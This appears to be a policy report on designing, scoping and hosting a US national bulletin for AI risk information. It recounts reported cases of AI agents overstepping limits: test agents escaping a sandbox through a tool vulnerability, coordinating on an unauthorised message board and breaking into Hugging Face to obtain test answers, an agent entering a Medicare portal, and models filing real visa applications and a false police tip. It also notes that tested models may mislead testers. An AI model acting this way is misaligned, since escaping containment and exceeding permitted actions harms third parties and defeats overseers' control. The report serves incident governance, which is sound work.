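# A national bulletin for sharing AI risk information: how to design it, run it and govern it

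## What an AI risk bulletin is and what exists already

An AI risk bulletin is a service that takes in reports of problems with AI systems, checks them, and sends notices to the people who can act on them. Those people might be a hospital's security team, a rival developer whose model has the same weakness, or anyone who uses the product. Pilots, doctors and network administrators have had similar services for decades, but only parts of one exist for AI.

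"Bulletin" means the whole service, including intake. A notice is one item the service issues, such as an urgent alert, an advisory or a monthly digest. A report is what a developer, user, researcher or victim sends in. It stays a report until somebody has checked it and decided who needs to know.

### The things people report

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an AI assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines. Five different things could then be worth reporting.

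- An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or broke a limit that someone had set on it. The assistant tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and she takes it and falls ill.
- A *near miss* is an event that did not become an incident but plausibly could have. The assistant gives the same bad advice, but the customer asks the pharmacist before she swallows anything.
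- A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone can exploit. A stranger who types the right phrase can make the assistant reveal other customers' prescriptions. The weakness is there whether or not anyone has used it.
- A *flaw* is any behaviour outside the system's stated intent and scope, whether or not security comes into it. The assistant starts recommending investments.
- An *evaluation finding* is a test result that shows a dangerous capability, a weak safeguard or an unsafe tendency. Before launch, a tester asks in a hundred different ways how to get round the limits on buying a controlled drug, and the assistant explains it thirty times.

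The categories overlap. The prescription leak is both a vulnerability and a flaw, and it is also an evaluation finding if a tester found it first. People who write about AI failures also define the terms differently. Anderson's *ARVA Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* explains that the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which keeps a public database of AI vulnerabilities, includes silent, unintentional failures such as discrimination in its definition of "vulnerability". The US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that never became law, defines a "safety incident" as an event that increases the risk of harm, so the near miss at the pharmacy would count as an incident. Two tallies of "AI incidents" may therefore include different kinds of events.

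Terminology in US federal documents has also become more confusing since late September 2026. President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In the industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. But the order's legal definition refers to the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence, so a federal "SI system" may be an ordinary AI system. Statutes keep the old term, California's governor has told state agencies to keep it too, and Giella found both terms on the same federal web page.

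The change also renamed an office important to any bulletin, the centre for advanced AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, then became CAISI, and is now CAISSI. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST describes it as industry's primary contact point in government for testing commercial systems.

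In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves in pursuit of a goal). It includes a federal term that is new in substance, *control incident*. A control incident occurs when an AI agent, with no instruction from its operator or an attacker, does something serious that breaches the limits its operator set or weakens human oversight of it, even if nobody outside the company notices.

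Anthropic disclosed a likely example that month. A model under test was given the task of filling in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Nobody had hacked the model. If an attacker had planted text on a web page telling it to go to the real site, the agencies would not treat the event as primarily a control incident, because they consider a model that follows an attacker's instructions to be acting on instructions. A control incident has an AI system as its source, while a cybersecurity incident has a computer system as its target, so a single event can be both.

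### Warning, storing, reporting and responding

An AI risk bulletin warns organizations when a flaw found in someone else's AI system may also be in theirs. If a pharmacy's AI assistant starts leaking prescriptions, engineers should take it offline and work out what leaked, which is incident response. The company should also notify an authority by a deadline if the law requires it. Some weeks later, a researcher may add the case to a public database for people who study such failures. All of this can go well while forty other pharmacies keep running the same assistant with the same flaw because nobody has warned them.

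The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its slides from a NIST workshop in May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), compare three of these activities roughly as follows.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
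| Timing | Continuous | After the incident, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Two-way or many-way | One-way, usually from company to authority | Two-way or many-way |
| Main actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

A bulletin belongs mostly in the first column. Peers who share information can talk to each other directly, but a bulletin has an editor who decides what to publish and may decide wrongly. Databases have no column of their own because they can store findings from any of the three activities.

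The Forum also warned against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations, and against assuming that a reporting mandate gives anyone the capacity to respond. The Forum's members are the companies that would bear those obligations, so they have an interest in keeping information sharing separate from mandatory reporting, but that seems a poor reason to dismiss the point.

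A company has good reason not to send a tip to a bulletin if it suspects the tip will count as a formal admission to a regulator. A legal deadline for notifying an authority also doesn't ensure that someone who could help the forty pharmacies is on call.

### From software lists to a proposed AI hub

Nearly every proposal for an AI bulletin borrows from software security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which began in 1999 and is funded by the US government, gives each publicly known software vulnerability one standard name. A network administrator who reads that name in a warning can look up the same vulnerability that the vendor and the researcher are discussing. Castro, in *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*, counts hundreds of organisations in 40 countries as partners in the programme. NIST feeds the CVE list into its National Vulnerability Database,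 where its analysts add their assessments.

The CVE system is an imperfect fit for AI because its entries describe flaws in products and have no place for events, such as a customer receiving the wrong dose. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged developers to share more about incidents, "including through collaborative channels", but the detailed US proposals came four years later.

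Castro made the first of these proposals in April 2024 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He wanted Congress to have NIST's new AI Safety Institute build two national databases, one of incidents and one of vulnerabilities in the large models that other products are built on. Existing agencies would keep collecting their own cases, and the institute would combine their lists. The consumer product regulator, for example, would keep its recall list and record when AI was the cause. Only cases of tangible harm would count as incidents, so near misses would be excluded.

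Two months later the Federation of American Scientists published a broader plan. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST, at a cost of $10–25 million a year. Its definitions came from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, which separates AI incidents from AI "hazards" that could plausibly lead to one. The plan drew on the CVE list and on aviation's confidential reporting system, which NASA runs as a neutral party on behalf of the aviation regulator. People could report without revealing their names to anyone but the hub's staff. In January 2025 Robusto, one of the four co-authors, made the case again in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Robusto now put more weight on legislation, arguing that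 a statute would make the hub last and let it promise confidentiality. Congress created neither Castro's databases nor the hub.

These plans were meant more to inform the government than to warn anyone, though Castro did want the vulnerability database to help downstream developers protect themselves. The closest the hub plan came to a warning service was rewarding organisations that contributed reports, which might get real-time or fuller access to everyone else's. The public would often see less detail than officials.

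US Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure AI Act in May 2024. The bill would have given NIST 180 days to start incorporating AI vulnerabilities into its database, and a year to set up a voluntary public database of AI safety and security incidents. CISA would have had to incorporate AI vulnerabilities into the CVE list. Reports of the same event would have shared one identifier, and priority would have gone to critical infrastructure systems, high-severity cases and widely used products. A House companion followed. A more modest House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have required only a report on establishing such a database, according to Robusto. It cleared the House science committee on 25 September 2024. All three bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

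The White House took up part of the idea in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which called for an AI-ISAC (a membership body for sharing threat information) and better federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. NIST has worked mainly on incident response. In *AI Incident Management*, its slides for the May 2026 workshop, which more than 400 people took part in, NIST planned two strands of guidance, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. When NIST announced the workshop report on 2 November, in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), it still listed "incident information sharing" as an area for future work.

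### The channels in December 2026

The United States has no single national AI risk bulletin. It has a set of partial channels.

| Channel | What it carries | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Mostly harms that the press has reported | Cases no journalist heard of, including most near misses inside companies |
| Company security bulletins | Vulnerabilities in the company's own products, usually with a fix | Bad model behaviour that is not a security hole; other companies' products |
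| Industry sharing | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Users, deployers and developers outside the group |
| Government channels | Reports to authorities, software vulnerabilities, some published evaluations | A regular flow of checked warnings back to those at risk |

The best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's incident monitor. Croxton and colleagues judged in 2024 that media reports probably capture a small fraction of incidents, and that both collections are more useful for public accountability than for government analysis. They also noted that each collection depends on its host's continued support.

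Company security bulletins work well when an AI problem looks like an ordinary software problem. In June 2025, Microsoft published an advisory, with a CVE number, for a vulnerability in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a user's data by sending a specially written email, without the user clicking anything. The pharmacy's bad dosing advice would probably never appear in such a bulletin, because there is no attacker and perhaps no patch. Companies sometimes disclose that sort of behaviour separately, and they decide what to reveal. Anthropic's public account of the incidents it disclosed in October did not name the affected systems, as Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

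The Frontier Model Forum runs an arrangement for its member developers to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and what the Forum calls capabilities of concern. According to the Forum's slides, the arrangement plays no part in mandatory reporting.

Government channels have multiplied in 2026, and most of them carry information into government. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a June order that called for a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities, a narrower job than collecting AI incidents. After Anthropic's disclosure in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, declared that companies must disclose and remedy incidents. Aydogan reports that its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. Days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official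 at the Department of War, to design the reporting process. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA followed the next day and includes notifying government and sharing information publicly, but both are voluntary.

Some information already reaches the public. In May 2026, CAISSI's predecessor published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites that evaluation. An occasional evaluation of one model is useful to people considering deploying it, but it is far from a service that reliably tells people when something changes.

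Reporting duties also tend to assume that the developer knows what happened, but the developer of an open model that others run on their own machines might never see the damage it causes. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that open models and freely downloaded agents need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads.

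The Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026 shows the effect of these gaps. During a security evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, California officials said that the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the EU. GovAI adds that the public learned of this and similar recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Matias and Zhang recount that once the news was out, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This is only one case, but it is a good argument for a bulletin because a warning about one company's failure led others to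 look for their own.

There is a national framework for managing AI risk, but no national bulletin. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions. *Govern* covers policies and who is accountable for what; *Map* covers the setting in which a system works and what could go wrong there; *Measure* covers testing and tracking those risks; and *Manage* covers deciding which risks to deal with first and acting on them. The framework is for organising work inside an institution, so it does not collect incidents or warn anyone about them. It is also voluntary, and NIST is not a regulator, so a bulletin based on the framework alone could not compel companies to report.

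## Deciding what the bulletin is for and what goes into it

The bulletin's designers need to decide what it is for before they define "incident" or debate borderline cases, because a single event can call for several quite different reports depending on that purpose.

A pharmacy chain's AI assistant might reveal other customers' prescriptions to anyone who types a certain phrase. The forty other pharmacies running the same assistant need one paragraph about the leak today, even if it has gaps. A researcher who studies why assistants leak data needs the full sequence of events but can wait months for it. A regulator considering a fine wants to know who at the company knew about the leak, and when. A congressional committee is mostly interested in whether such leaks are becoming more common.

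| Purpose | Decision that depends on the report | How soon | What the report needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning others | Whether to switch off or fix a similar system | Hours or days | Product, version, what happened, what to do |
| Learning from patterns | Which safeguards to change | Weeks or months | Causes, order of events, what stopped it |
| Holding a developer to account | Whether to order a remedy or a penalty | By a legal deadline | Evidence of who knew what and when |
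| Informing policy | Whether to change a rule or a budget | Once or twice a year | Comparable categories, and how widely people use the system |

The need to know how widely people use a system is easy to overlook. A count of incidents can rise while a technology gets safer, because more people are using it. Sean McGregor, who heads the non-profit that runs the AI Incident Database, gives the example of self-driving cars in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). They are spreading while becoming safer per mile.

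Governments have required cyber incident reports without first deciding what the information is for. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a US government count of 13 incident forms and 10 websites. Of the 22 federal agencies that require reports, only three accept another agency's form. Healey's framework ties each reporting requirement to a public policy purpose. An agency should first name the actions and decisions that the information will drive, then use those to set the deadline and the fields on the form. Healey expects attempts to harmonise the forms to keep failing until governments have worked out what they need to know.

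Nine security organisations had asked CISA for something similar when it was preparing its own reporting rule. The Cyber Threat Alliance's *Framework for Cyber Incident Reporting* lists four possible purposes: identifying trends, warning similar organisations, directing a response, and assessing harm. Each purpose requires a different amount of detail, so the group wanted CISA to specify the purposes in the regulation. The list does not include punishing companies, which is unsurprising for an industry proposal.

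The main purpose of a national AI bulletin should be warning, because existing American channels do so little of it. Its second purpose should be learning from patterns. Analysts can use the same reports for this after the urgent warnings have gone out, provided the operator later collects the missing details. Policymakers can use the resulting digests. Evidence from other industries shows that accountability fits badly with these purposes.

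### What nine other industries do

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews how nine American industries handle incident reports: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes any reporting system in terms of seven design choices.

| Design choice | Options |
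|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or mandatory by law |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
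| Action after the report | Information sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

A risk can be reported at different stages. A hazard is a condition inside the system, such as an AI assistant's tendency to double the dose of a painkiller. When a pharmacy puts the assistant on its website, the hazard becomes a situation. A near miss or a harm event can follow as soon as a customer asks about a dose. A bulletin that accepts only harm events can't warn anyone until a customer is ill.

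Wei and Heim found that a system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but few do in practice because the two goals require conflicting designs. An engineer who might voluntarily report a mistake to a neutral body will hesitate to tell an agency that can fine the company. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need several systems, each with one goal.

That is a good reason to keep a warning bulletin out of enforcement, but regulators would then still need a channel of their own. Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide how, when and what to report after their agents break out of a test, and a bulletin with no enforcement role would leave that decision with them.

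The nine industries also gather reports from many kinds of people. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff sent 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had also sent in. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, with separate ones for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and other groups. American drug safety instead has one main system, MedWatch, with different forms for different reporters.

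Pesticides may be the closest match to AI. Many people handle them, and they can hurt people far from the field where a farmer sprayed them. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments all help with reporting. Wei and Heim think AI's distribution chains could become at least as complicated.

They are less impressed by independent databases. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, while the main database of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, dam engineers and professional organisations. In eight of the nine industries, the reporting regime includes more than an independent database.

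These comparisons have limits. A bird strike leaves physical damage and the pilot will notice it, but an AI agent's misconduct on someone else's website can go unnoticed for months. Wei and Heim also exclude cases in which outsiders compromise an AI system, but a bulletin needs to include them.

### AI as target, tool or source of harm

McGregor told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that the AI Incident Database had taken in 6,173 reports over eight years, and described them as 6,173 debates. Some of the debate was over names, since "accidents" leaves out intentional harm and "vulnerabilities" are not events. McGregor advised being specific about the type of incident, and the slides divide the field into three families.

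- AI as the target: an attacker goes after an AI system, for example by tricking the pharmacy's assistant into revealing prescriptions.
- AI as a tool of misuse: a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example by cloning a voice to defraud a bank.
- AI as the source of unintended harm: the system fails or misbehaves although nobody wanted it to. The bad dosing advice belongs here.

Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, drew a similar distinction at the same workshop when discussing NIST's guidance on responding to cyber incidents. An AI system can be the victim or target, or it can be a deceiver, either helping an attacker with phishing or serving a defender as a decoy.

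McGregor holds that information about unintended harm is politically the hardest of the three to collect, because a company needs a catalogue of its product's accidents to improve the product, and an injured customer's lawyer would want the same catalogue. Hoefer makes this point about the new federal guidance, saying that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. McGregor considers security information technically harder to collect but commercially simpler, because companies already work together to keep attackers out.

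McGregor argues from experience and gives no figures, but the argument fits what companies do. For instance, the information that the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share does not include accidents. Several developers did publish accounts of their agents' misbehaviour in 2026, but hardly any of those cases involved a person with an obvious claim for damages, so they are weak evidence against McGregor's argument.

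McGregor also points out that governments deploy a lot of AI themselves, so they have their own interest in collecting records of its failures. A bulletin could avoid the problem by starting with accidents in federal agencies' systems, because the government already has those records and does not need to persuade a company's lawyers to release them.

The volume of possible misuse cases is a problem because AI can help with almost any kind of wrongdoing. McGregor describes their number as approaching infinity. One of McGregor's rules helps to divide them up. If a company hosts a model that is supposed to refuse a request and the model complies, the company has a security incident. If the model has no guardrail against the request, the case is simply misuse.

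### Control incidents and near misses

Most of the agent failures of 2026 are in the family of unintended harm, and the federal term for the serious ones is *control incident*. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, applies the term to "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the operator's explicit or implicit limits or weaken human oversight. These incidents can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use. The agencies' examples go beyond hacking to include an agent moving machinery without permission, contacting outsiders or making unauthorised financial transactions.

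A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Suppose an agent in a test finds a working password for the company's payroll system and tries to use it, but a firewall happens to block the attempt. If nothing else would have stopped the agent, other companies would want to know about the attempt.

The definition excludes anything an attacker directs the agent to do, including through a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model. This distinction is sensible because the company has to respond to an attack by keeping hostile instructions away from the agent, whereas if the agent went beyond its task unprompted, the company has to work out why.

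An intake form shouldn't ask whether a person was behind the incident, because the victim of a break-in usually can't tell at first. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible for the attack on it. The bulletin's operator should take the report first and classify it later.

The word "significant" also has no agreed scale. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work and, for now, ask each organisation to set its own criteria. Two laboratories could therefore see the same behaviour in their agents and disagree about whether it was significant.

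The federal definition is a useful category for a bulletin, but it is too narrow to be the entry requirement because it covers only agents that cross a limit. If a pharmacy's chatbot recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller, it has not compromised anyone's security or oversight, but other pharmacies still need to know.

### A four-question inclusion test

If the bulletin exists mainly to warn people, these questions would do most of the work of deciding what goes in:

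1. Does the problem lie in an AI system, or does AI make it materially worse?
2. Could the same thing happen to someone other than the person reporting it?
3. Is there something those other people could do about it?
4. Would they otherwise find out too late?

The operator should issue a notice if the answer to all four questions is yes. If the problem could recur but nobody can yet do anything about it, the operator adds the report to the pool for pattern analysis and may include it in a digest. If another service will warn the same people in time, the operator passes the report to that service. For example, a software vulnerability with an ordinary fix can go through the CVE system.

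The list does not include actual harm, although harm should affect how urgently the operator treats a report. Castro's 2024 proposal would have counted only cases of tangible harm, which would exclude most of the agent incidents below. Reports of those incidents are among the most useful warnings anyone could have sent in 2026.

| Case | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Other developers run similar tests | Urgent alert |
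| Medicare statistics portal | Other agencies have similar portals | Urgent alert on first discovery |
| 20 visa applications | Other developers' test agents may reach live websites | Advisory |
| False police tip | Same as the visa applications | Same advisory |
| Jailbreak | Whether the trick works on other products | Advisory, or a report to the one vendor |
| Deepfake fraud | Whether the method is new | Usually the digest |
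| Test result with no event | Whether it tells anyone what to fix | Advisory or digest |

The breach of Hugging Face began during a routine test in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more secret model that it used only for internal research. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. The agents began communicating through Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages. They then exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the actions were an unintended by-product of the models trying to solve the test.

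The evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a Redwood Research contractor, found that the agents had coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to get the answers to their test. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

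This case easily passes all four questions. Any company that tests agents in a sandbox could have the same problem, and it could check the shared tools inside its sandbox the same day. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI identified its models as the cause on 21 July, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). A short alert could have gone out on either date. OpenAI published its detailed findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, which was soon enough to help others learn from the incident but rather late to warn them.

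There had been earlier signs. Jackson and Ford report that an OpenAI team noticed an agent's message-board activity in late May, and OpenAI's report says that agents compromised Artifactory in early July and caused an outage. The federal definitions did not exist yet, but the outage looks like a control incident in its own right, and the May activity was at least a near miss. A notice in June would have taken very little effort, though it might not have made others look harder, because an engineer who read that agents were leaving each other messages might well have dismissed it.

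The Medicare case is less dramatic but may be a better argument for a bulletin. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the responsible agency, until 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

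Twelve weeks passed between the access and the notification. Fischer and Presta say that OpenAI had known for a month by then, and that it sent its message to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. In effect, it had delayed a warning until it had a report fit for an inquiry. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the Australian government too. A bulletin with a known address and a rule welcoming incomplete reports might have cut several weeks from OpenAI's delay, but it could not have helped before OpenAI discovered the breach.

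Anthropic's two best-known cases did little damage. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and that none went any further. The State Department said its systems were never compromised. In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Both cases probably meet the federal definition of a control incident, if submitting real forms in a test counts as "significant".

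Together, the two episodes suggest a specific warning that a test agent with access to live websites may submit something to a real institution. Either episode alone could look like an oddity. Fischer and Presta report a more serious case, in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. They report that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for a comment. A warning bulletin should accept reports from both the company that built the model and the one that ran the test, since it may be unclear which of them should report.

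A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. It is never primarily a control incident, because somebody is telling the model what to do. Under McGregor's rule, it is a security incident if the host meant the model to refuse. If the jailbreak works only on one company's chatbot, the reporter should tell that company. If the same wording works on models from four companies, it belongs in the bulletin, because all four need to know, as do the businesses that have built products on their models.

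Deepfake fraud would fill the bulletin if the operator published a notice for every case. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million financial scam in which general-purpose AI played a part. Suppose criminals carry out a fraud on that scale by faking a finance director's face on a video call. The harm is enormous, but banks and police already warn companies to confirm large payments through a separate channel, so a notice about one more case would add little. Ordinary cases like this belong in the digest, where readers can see trends in the numbers. The operator should issue a notice at once if criminals use a method that defeats the usual confirmation.

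Finally, a test result may not be tied to any event. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, released in December 2024, which OpenAI rated a "medium" risk in two categories, one of which covers nuclear threats, only seven months after an earlier model had scored lower. This helps anyone tracking how fast capabilities grow, but a hospital cannot act on it. A finding that a particular safeguard fails in a particular way is much more useful, both to people who rely on the safeguard and to people who want to get round it, so its release needs separate care. Reassuring results also need care. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead their testers, and that no reliable method yet exists to minimise this.

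### Frontier models only, or ordinary agents too?

All five agent cases above involved models from large developers. That could be a reason for a bulletin to cover only frontier models (the most capable ones) and leave everything else to existing agencies.

This has practical advantages. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, the bill would apply incident-reporting duties to any developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power. The bill's strictest tier would contain roughly five companies. An operator with a small staff could know the safety team at each of them and call when a report made no sense. National security is another reason. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes tracking and countering threats to the state, which would exclude incidents such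 as bad advice from a pharmacy's chatbot. The federal agencies also wrote their October practices primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they say some of the practices may apply to deployers.

Matias and Zhang wrote a response to the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab. They argue that a threshold based on computing power is misplaced because it cannot account for agents. A less capable model that can spend money and browse the web may do more damage than a more capable one that can only answer questions. They would judge risk by how autonomously the system acts, where people use it and what tools it has.

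By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were for use in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Meta's Muse, a system for agents that came out in September, quickly passed four million users. These figures measure exposure, but not how often such agents go wrong. Nobody can know that without collecting reports.

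The famous cases came from large developers, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those companies have teams that read their agents' logs and journalists follow them closely. When an open model misbehaves on a small firm's server, the developer can't see it, and the firm may not realise anyone would want to know. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, much as pesticide reporting does.

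The frontier-only side is right that each additional kind of reporter brings more duplicates, more mistaken reports and more cases of misuse, which McGregor expects to be endless. Staff busy sorting through fake celebrity videos could miss another incident like the Hugging Face one. But that mostly affects which reports staff should read first, not who should be allowed to submit them. Much of the case for a narrow scope also comes from laws that impose duties and penalties, where it matters a great deal who is covered. A voluntary bulletin can accept a report from a small company without burdening it.

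On balance, the broader scope is better, with a strict order of priority. Reports about agents that act without supervision, hold powerful permissions or work in places such as hospitals should be handled first, whoever built the model. An operator that can afford only a few staff could reasonably start by soliciting reports from frontier developers alone. Even then, its form should have an "other" box, and someone should read what people submit there. The University of Toronto's experimental worm ran on publicly available models, and if a real one appears, the first person to notice may be a network administrator who has no contact with frontier laboratories.

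## Choosing who runs the bulletin

The choice of host determines much of what people report to the bulletin. A network administrator who finds an AI worm on the office machines will hesitate to report it to a host that could fine the company.

There is broad support for building a system to share AI risk information, but that support doesn't settle who should run it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs. It ranked sharing information and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and it calls for dedicated, trusted systems that connect AI labs, other industries and government. Some of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services. Their disclosure statement names several recommendations that could bring those firms business, but incident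 sharing is not one of them.

### Six criteria

- *Technical skill.* Staff must be able to tell within hours whether a strange log is a nuisance or a danger to other companies. They need to understand AI models as well as networks.
- *Trust of those who report.* An engineer has to believe that the host will keep a name secret and won't pass a tip to a competitor.
- *Distance from enforcement.* The host shouldn't be able to punish the people who report to it, or work down the corridor from someone who can.
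- *Power to reach recipients.* Forty pharmacies will not act on a notice from an organisation they have never heard of.
- *Secure handling.* The inbox will hold descriptions of weaknesses that nobody has fixed, so spies and criminals will want to read it.
- *Stable money.* People won't build a habit of reporting to a service that may close next spring.

Reporters' trust and distance from enforcement should matter most in choosing a host. A bulletin has nothing to send without candid reports, and a host that betrays one reporter may never regain the trust of the others. A host that lacks technical skill can hire it, although it has to compete with AI companies' salaries. One that lacks reach can send notices through organisations that recipients already follow.

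### The candidates compared

The ratings below are judgements, and people who know these organisations well might move some of them by a step.

| Candidate | Skill | Trust | Distance from enforcement | Reach | Security | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Strong on models | Fair | Fair | Weak | Strong | Yearly budget |
| CISA | Strong on networks | Fair | Fair, and shrinking | Strong | Strong | Yearly budget, depleted staff |
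| New AI-ISAC | Unknown | Fair | Depends on the government's role | Potentially strong | Unknown | Undecided |
| Industry body | Strong | Strong among members only | Strong, unless it polices members | Weak outside industry | Fair | Members' fees |
| Independent nonprofit | Fair | Strong among researchers | Strong | Weak | Fair at best | Grants |
| Neutral agency under contract | Has to hire it | Strong | Strong | Has to borrow it | Strong | Depends on the agency that pays |

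CAISI already tests models from American and foreign developers, and its parent, NIST, cannot fine anybody. But NIST's list of the centre's duties includes evaluations, guidelines and standards, not taking in incident reports or warning users. The list also includes guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensuring US dominance of international standards, so an official at Services Australia might hesitate to send the centre a candid account of a breach. American developers also have reason to be cautious, because the centre may evaluate a company's next model soon after reading its incident report.

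The Federation of American Scientists tried to ease such worries in its 2024 hub plan by guaranteeing that only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. That guarantee would do little to reassure a company that worries mainly about the government.

NIST also has a mixed record at running a daily service. In February 2024 it sharply cut back its analysis of new entries in its National Vulnerability Database, creating a backlog of thousands. NIST blamed the growing number of vulnerabilities and a change in support from other agencies.

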